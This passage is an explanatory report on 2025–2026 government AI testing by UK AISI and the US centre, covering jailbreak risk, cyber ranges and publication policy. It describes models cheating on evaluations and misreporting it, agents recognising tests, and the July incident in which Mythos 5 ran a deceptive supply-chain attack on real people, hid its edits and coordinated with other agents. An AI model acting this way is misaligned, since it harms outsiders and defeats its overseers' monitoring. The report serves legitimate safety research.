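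But one of the four might publish the jailbreak. If the company took a month to repair the weakness, about 17 of the 200 people might try to use it in that time, but the expected number would be less than one if the repair came within a day. In this example, the speed of repair matters more than whether the attack took seven hours or ten.

All these numbers are invented, and a real company would find some of them very hard to estimate. Red-teamers can measure how difficult an attack is for experts, but they can't tell how many people want to build a weapon. Setting out the argument lets a critic challenge a particular estimate instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe".

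Failed attacks are limited evidence that a safeguard works. If 300 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a 1% success rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation may understate the risk, because real attackers learn from failures and copy each other instead of choosing methods at random.

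A successful attack doesn't prove that serious harm would follow, because the model's answers may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. But the jailbreaks in UK AISI's report produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Imperfect safeguards can still be worthwhile because they delay misuse. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and the point when criminals can easily get it. Governments can use this time to prepare, for example by improving detection of disease outbreaks. The buffer may be short, since the institute's 2025 report put the best downloadable models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

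## The American centre's turn to national security, 2025 to 2026

By mid-2026 the most capable model that anyone could download was Chinese. The American centre's best-known public work was measuring how far such models trailed the leading American ones. The centre was also testing unreleased American models, but the public learned less and less about those tests.

### A new name and remit

The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). But he also wanted the centre to keep commercial AI secure.

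Under its current remit, published by NIST, the centre must focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This probably means less work on dangers that researchers expect but can't yet demonstrate, such as losing control of a future system. The centre must also examine foreign models for backdoors and covert political influence, and assess how the United States compares with its competitors.

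According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the centre continued to test models, although it had been expected to move from safety to speeding up AI. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers and continued to work with other agencies. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI before federal agencies use it.

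### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its first assessment of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 September 2025. It then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that November. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 in hacking and mathematics.

The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks and compared it with two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic:

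| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
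| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | Not given | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | All subjects | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

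CAISI calculates the combined score using item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

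CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek had reported scores level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. All four models tested did so well in mathematics that those tests barely separated them, but DeepSeek V4 Pro fell far behind GPT-5.5 in hacking and abstract reasoning and on PortBench. CAISI had kept the PortBench tasks private, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks were not public either, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training.

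CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which helps guard against picking ones that favoured American models. But the size of the lag also depends on how CAISI combined the scores. It gave the five subjects equal weight, so one benchmark of abstract puzzles counted as much as all three mathematics tests. The gap in mathematics alone is much smaller.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which fits poorly when a model is excellent at mathematics but weak at puzzles. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the hacking exercises and estimated its full score statistically, so the 32% figure is less certain than a score from a complete run.

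CAISI's computing limits may also have led it to underestimate the models' abilities. It allowed one million "weighted" tokens for each hacking task, a count that heavily discounts the text a model reads. UK AISI had found that higher limits could greatly improve hacking results, although its limits aren't directly comparable with CAISI's. A higher limit could have raised every model's score, though not necessarily by the same amount.

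CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model similar enough in both price and performance. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. The comparison covered only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failures.

### GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable downloadable model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, then about four months old. A single lag figure for "Chinese AI" would therefore hide the shorter lag in hacking, which matters to people defending computer networks.

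CAISI also tested whether instructions planted in emails, calendars or documents could take control of an agent running on GLM-5.2. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other Chinese models but easier than American ones.

GLM-5.2's safeguards gave uneven protection. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks, but it never refused in ten longer tests that involved writing code to exploit software flaws. Its safeguards seem to have depended on whether a request sounded malicious. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct. A determined user could also remove the safeguards, as with any downloadable model.

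### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make its weights public by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July, giving network defenders a few days' warning before anyone could download the weights.

The first test, ExploitBench, came from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. Models get credit for intermediate steps, so Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice.

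The second test was The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network. It has 32 steps and about 20 computers. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. The table combines results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the American average on ExploitBench, which comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*:

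| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run code of its choice | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The one success still matters because it showed that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly defended network without human help once it had a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company's network would probably be harder to attack.

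The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training one model on another's output) may explain the gap. A model trained this way might learn to imitate good answers without learning to recover from mistakes during a long attack. The two institutes did not test that explanation.

### Weaknesses in the Kimi K3 comparison

The institutes called the assessment preliminary and ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted. Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores came from several kinds of task. Kimi K3 could be better or worse at attacking software other than a browser engine. The UK AI Security Institute planned to run its broader tests once the weights were public.

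The success rate on the simulated network is also uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is better evidence of a gap because it uses information from the failed attempts as well.

A fixed token limit can also penalise a model that uses many tokens per step, because it might run out of tokens while still making progress. To check for this, testers would need to raise the limit and see whether Kimi K3 caught up or repeated its mistakes.

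The institutes turned off outer safeguards such as filters on the American models to measure their full ability, which criminals usually can't do. An attacker may find a weaker model that doesn't refuse more useful than a stronger one whose provider blocks the request and bans the account. The assessment compares what the models can do, so the American models' practical advantage to a criminal is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

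CAISI's job includes helping American technology compete with China's, so readers may also suspect bias. But the centre followed the Chinese developers' recommended settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and reproduced some of their published results to check its set-up. For GLM-5.2, it also used a special mathematics prompt from Z.ai, without which scores fell by 5–10%. Britain's participation in the Kimi K3 assessment is further reassurance. The choice of models is harder to defend, because the public learns little about weaknesses in American models from a series of detailed reports on Chinese ones.

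### New agreements and another change of director

In April 2026, the Commerce Department appointed Chris Fall to lead CAISI after the White House removed Collin Burns four days into the job. On 5 May, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements allow tests before and after a model's release, including in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce.

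NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, as they had for UK AISI. The public has seen reports on only a few of these evaluations.

Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. The removal made the terms harder for outsiders to check, but it does not show that the department cancelled the agreements.

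Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head. Raman therefore had to run both the centre and the much larger agency that contains it.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved the central decisions on AI models' hacking ability to security agencies. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified benchmark for the models. These agencies set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models reach it.

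The government then asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to "trusted partners". These partners include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their systems. Trump also ordered a clearinghouse where AI developers and infrastructure operators could work together on such repairs.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected it because he feared it would slow innovation. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition after the limit fell to 30 days. Thirty days is longer than the two weeks a thorough test sometimes gets, but it also has to cover repairs and any dispute about the findings.

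The order leaves a developer free to refuse. It is unclear what happens if the 30 days end before the agencies finish, or if the agencies and the developer disagree. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, argues that a company could release the model anyway but would fear retaliation. It also doubts that the agencies have enough staff, since CISA had lost a third of its workforce.

The Commerce Department, and therefore CAISI, has only a consultative role in creating the benchmark. This makes some sense, because the NSA knows more than a civilian measurement agency about how foreign states attack computers. But CAISI had experience testing frontier models, and an agency that understands attacks doesn't necessarily know how to elicit a model's best performance.

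Without waiting for the new process, the Commerce Department's export control office told Anthropic ten days after the order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, according to Transformer, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities. People closer to the president made the main decisions.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

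On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as a pause while the government implemented the new order. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, says it covers reports on the abilities of leading models. The government has not published the instruction, so its exact scope is uncertain.

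Later accounts made the halt sound complete. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", but by then it had published two assessments of Chinese models since the instruction. It has since published a draft guide to uplift studies. The known record is narrower than a complete ban:

| Type of material | What appeared after 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|
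| Separate reports on leading American models | None known |
| American scores in reports on Chinese models | Named models in the GLM-5.2 report; unnamed models in the Kimi K3 assessment |
| Reports on Chinese models | GLM-5.2 on 17 July and Kimi K3 on 23 July |
| Guidance for testers and developers | Advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to uplift studies on 24 November |
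| The classified benchmark and its threshold | Nothing |

The GLM-5.2 report includes hacking scores for three named American models. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38%. Six days later, the Kimi K3 assessment gave only averages for unnamed American models. The change could reflect a stricter rule, a request from companies or the wishes of the British partner.

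So the instruction seems to have stopped reports about American models rather than all the centre's research. Such reports were already rare, because CAISI's published assessments before June had mostly covered Chinese models. But the halt ended the prospect that the new agreements would soon produce public findings on Google's, Microsoft's or xAI's models.

The centre may also have begun publishing fewer assessments of Chinese models. NIST's AI news list shows none between the Kimi K3 assessment and early December. But the list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 report, and the gap could simply mean that a small staff was busy with other work.

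### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised the voluntary cyber tests that Trump ordered in June. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

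The White House invited AI companies to discuss the framework the next day, so the companies being tested probably learned more about it than the public did. Limiting disclosure makes sense if the purpose is to keep details from attackers, but it does not reassure people who worry that companies and officials will settle the rules between themselves.

On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still not public. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for information about it and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

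### A third name and a closer White House

The centre took its current name, CAISSI, after Trump's order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence". News agencies were using the name by 12 October. The centre's listed duties still covered testing, voluntary standards and foreign models.

A change in who directs the staff could matter more. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and relations with industry (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). For a centre with perhaps thirty employees, that would be a serious loss of experienced people.

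In an Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Formally, the centre still belonged to NIST, and Raman was still its acting director.

Critics worry that the White House could change or soften findings to please the AI industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because there may be no written order for Congress to examine. The concern does not rest on a known case, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing an altered result while the centre publishes nothing about individual American models.

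Supporters argue that closeness to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit, because CAISI's position inside NIST had left it with only a marginal role in the decision about Anthropic's models. The arrangement would be safer if its scientists could still record their conclusions independently, even when the president's advisers chose to ignore them.

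### Secrecy or publication

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. The national security case for secrecy is still serious. Criminals could use a detailed report to choose a model for each part of an attack and work out how much computing to buy. If the NSA based test tasks on secret intelligence, publishing them could reveal which threats and software flaws the agency knew about. A developer that knew the exact threshold might also adjust a model to score just below it.

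Supporters of the classified process can also point to the agencies' knowledge of real attacks. A university researcher can measure whether a model solves an exercise, but the NSA may know whether a hostile state could soon use that ability. Publishing findings before defenders have repaired their systems could help attackers.

These arguments are strongest for test tasks, attack methods and unreleased models, and weaker for overall scores on models the public already uses. The Kimi K3 assessment is awkward for the officials because it made public that a model about to become downloadable could attack weak networks and would not refuse. That information was useful to defenders, but probably at least as useful to criminals as a general score for a closed American model with filters and account bans would be. Officials might reply that the report revealed little that would have stayed secret,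 since anyone could soon have tested Kimi K3 independently.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA had expertise the country needed and wanted the two organisations to work together. He argued that public findings help outside researchers build better tests and businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had called for more money and support for the centre.

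The DeepSeek report shows why a shared public baseline is useful. The model appeared to lag by two months on the developer's benchmarks and by eight on CAISI's, and readers could examine both sets of results. Without similar reports on American models, readers must rely more on the companies' own figures or on testers abroad. UK AISI's practice of publishing some scores while withholding the tasks is one compromise.

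The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about mistakes inside the secret process, in which the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

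These assessors could check classified tasks without revealing them, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on government contracts, often from the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of companies. An extra review would use up some of the 30 days, although the federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

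The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model could help a bank or electricity company find flaws in its own systems before criminals do, but also give it an advantage over competitors the government left out. Publishing the criteria would let a rejected company challenge the decision without revealing anything about the classified tests.

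## Cyber testing and the July incident, 2026

The American centre has published no separate report on a leading American model since June 2026, so most public government evidence of those models' hacking ability comes from Britain. UK AISI tests models on single challenges, estimates the length of the tasks they can finish, and has them attack whole simulated networks.

### How UK AISI measures hacking ability

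Most single challenges are capture-the-flag exercises like those in the 2024 joint tests. They are easy to run and mark, but a real break-in takes many steps in sequence. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't retry would complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the attack 72% of the time. A small gain on single challenges can therefore mean a large gain in complete attacks.

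UK AISI also tracks models' time horizons, measured in hours of skilled human work. In December 2025 it reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, according to UK AISI, the length of cyber tasks that models could finish alone was doubling every few months, and the doubling time had shortened. Doubling every eight months amounts to growth by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, compared with a factor of 8 for doubling every four months.

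The institute describes the tasks behind this trend as a narrow set. The trend also depends on the computing budget for each attempt and on estimates of how long an expert would take. The trend is good evidence that ability is rising quickly, but a weak basis for predicting the month in which a model will be able to carry out a particular attack.

The most realistic tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model can safely try an attack from start to finish. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Ranges take a lot of work to build, so a model is often tested on one or two networks, with about ten attempts at each.

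### From Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of industry partners because of its hacking ability. A company has an interest in describing its product as powerful, so UK AISI's tests were a useful independent check. According to HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype*, the model was not much better than other recent ones at individual tasks, but it was the first to complete The Last Ones.

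Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's cyber ranges, and the institute ranked it among the strongest it had tested. Restricting access to Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders only a short head start over other companies' models.

UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's design also went through a security review. The designers did not plant a route for the attacker, so a model could succeed only by finding weaknesses they had left unintentionally.

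On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, the price of half an hour of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists these qualifications: UK AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. If all three models had the same head start, the error does not explain why only GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

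Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. A bigger problem for UK AISI is that a test every new model passes can't measure further improvement. The institute needs a harder range than Zero Energy, which was already its hardest. The NSA's classified benchmark may contain harder tasks, but outsiders can't compare the results.

The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). UK AISI expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. Until it does, nobody outside those companies can say whether OpenAI is ahead or was only tested first.

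### The lag of downloadable models

In July 2026, UK AISI found that two Chinese downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

Tests of closed models therefore give defenders some warning of what criminals will soon be able to download, but less than they used to. If the lag holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in the first half of 2027, though this is only a rough projection. Kimi K3, for example, completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview did, but in only one of ten attempts.

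### Cheating

High scores are misleading if a model reached them by breaking the rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. The institute uses the word without assuming the model meant to deceive anyone.

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor, itself a language model, read the full record of each attempt and flagged suspicious actions. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that they had found by hand. It can still miss cheating, so the true rates may be higher than those that Constantin (2026) gives in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*:

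| Model | Share of 475 runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. Across all five models, cheating did not increase with ability, and UK AISI suspects that training methods matter more. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the testing software for the answer.

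The table counts attempts rather than successes. UK AISI reads the records by hand before publishing any capability result, and says, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. This is reassuring about clumsy cheating, but staff can't count the cases they missed. The checks also take time, which testers often lack before a release. METR had serious trouble with cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

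When asked, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases a model admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which could have been an honest misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning was not much more reliable, and often did not mention the cheating. Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action in question. Other models discussed whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. UK AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning, so limited access makes it harder to detect cheating as well as to measure ability.

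In one case, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the institute acknowledged that the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. Four days after UK AISI published this account, agents in another of its tests began to act against people outside the institute.

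### Agents that recognise a test

A model can also distort a result by behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI put OpenClaw, a free AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, OpenClaw identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

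A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. It is also dangerous for an agent to wrongly conclude that everything around it is simulated, because it may then treat real people as part of the exercise.

### What happened in July

The test that led to the incident compared a new cyber range with an existing one. UK AISI asked seven models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, in 122 runs altogether. It gave them open internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both choices were common among testers.

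UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) supplies the number of Mythos 5 runs involved:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
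| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target may later use. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files and messages to real people and tried to mislead their AI coding assistants.

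One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and material for them to reuse. Later agents found and used these, so the runs were not independent. The figure of 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this without anything left by earlier agents.

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, stopped all related tests, and had isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days before anyone at the institute noticed.

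The people affected included the project's maintainers and other users of GitHub, the site that hosted it. The most serious attempts failed because a maintainer refused to approve the malicious code and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated system. UK AISI acknowledged that in several cases only a person's alertness had prevented the agent from succeeding. It found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

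### Why the agents went out of bounds

The agents reached the internet without escaping their sandboxes because UK AISI had left access open. Nobody had told them not to use it against outsiders or deceive people. The institute had assumed that models with safety training didn't need such instructions. It had accepted the risk of internet access for weaker models and, by its own account, did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved.

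Mistakes in the task also contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

A wish for publicity does not convincingly explain UK AISI's disclosure. The institute sells no models, its report describes the institute's own failures in detail, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules. According to the legal news service Out-Law, some commentators had suspected that similar disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July were a stunt to advertise how powerful the new models were.

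### The October analysis

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, the incident would be mainly a failure of test design. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks work partly from a summary of their work so far, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary. The additions suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the outside world so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing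 would hurt anyone and whether it was allowed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. That instruction appeared in the summary, and a model might give it more weight if it were in the user's request.

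Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that an AI must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Human programmers also use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion, so this pattern supports the researchers' hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's reasoning justifies what it is already doing.

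Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what models said and did was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm in 11–57% of the runs in which the model attacked.

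Opus 5.5 was the exception and did not attack. This may be less reassuring than it sounds, because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

UK AISI had examined GPT-6 Astra separately in September and found that it attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model sometimes justified an attack by saying that its target was simulated. But it also attacked when it was very unsure whether the target was real, and in some runs it attacked a target it had earlier called probably real. A model that holds back only when it is certain a target is real would also be dangerous outside a test.

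Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5's output described real people the same way. They also warn that false justifications in a model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic had found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason.

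UK AISI was investigating its own test, and it worked closely with the company whose model was involved. Anthropic published a separate analysis, and METR is conducting an independent review with access to the transcripts. That review should help outsiders judge whether the institute fairly assessed both its own role and the model's behaviour.

### New controls

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Several of its teams had spent the two months on security, with support from the NCSC, and had made three changes:

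| Before the incident | Change |
|---|---|
| Open internet access was standard in cyber tests | Staff must justify internet access, and finer controls limit what agents can reach |
| General security monitoring could detect a problem only after the fact | Monitoring built for the tests can flag or block actions as they happen |
| Test designs relied partly on the model staying within its task | Designs assume that a capable model may go out of bounds, and staff check that each task has a permitted solution |

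The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had argued in August for controls of this kind. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes him as saying that detection after an incident "will not be enough".

UK AISI already had some of the skills it needed. In March it had released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. In early July it had used frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. But a better sandbox would not have prevented the incident, because the agents left through a connection the testers had deliberately opened.

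### Realism and containment

Containment makes a test less like a real attack. Testers can copy common tools into a closed network, but an agent that needs an unusual tool will fail where a criminal could download it, so the test will underestimate what the model can do. A restricted network also gives the agent another sign that it is being tested, which could change its behaviour.

Live monitoring can spoil results too. If a monitor wrongly blocked one harmless action in every 1,000 and each block ended the run, a run of 1,000 harmless actions would have a 63% chance of ending early. A more tolerant monitor would interrupt fewer runs but might let a harmful action through.

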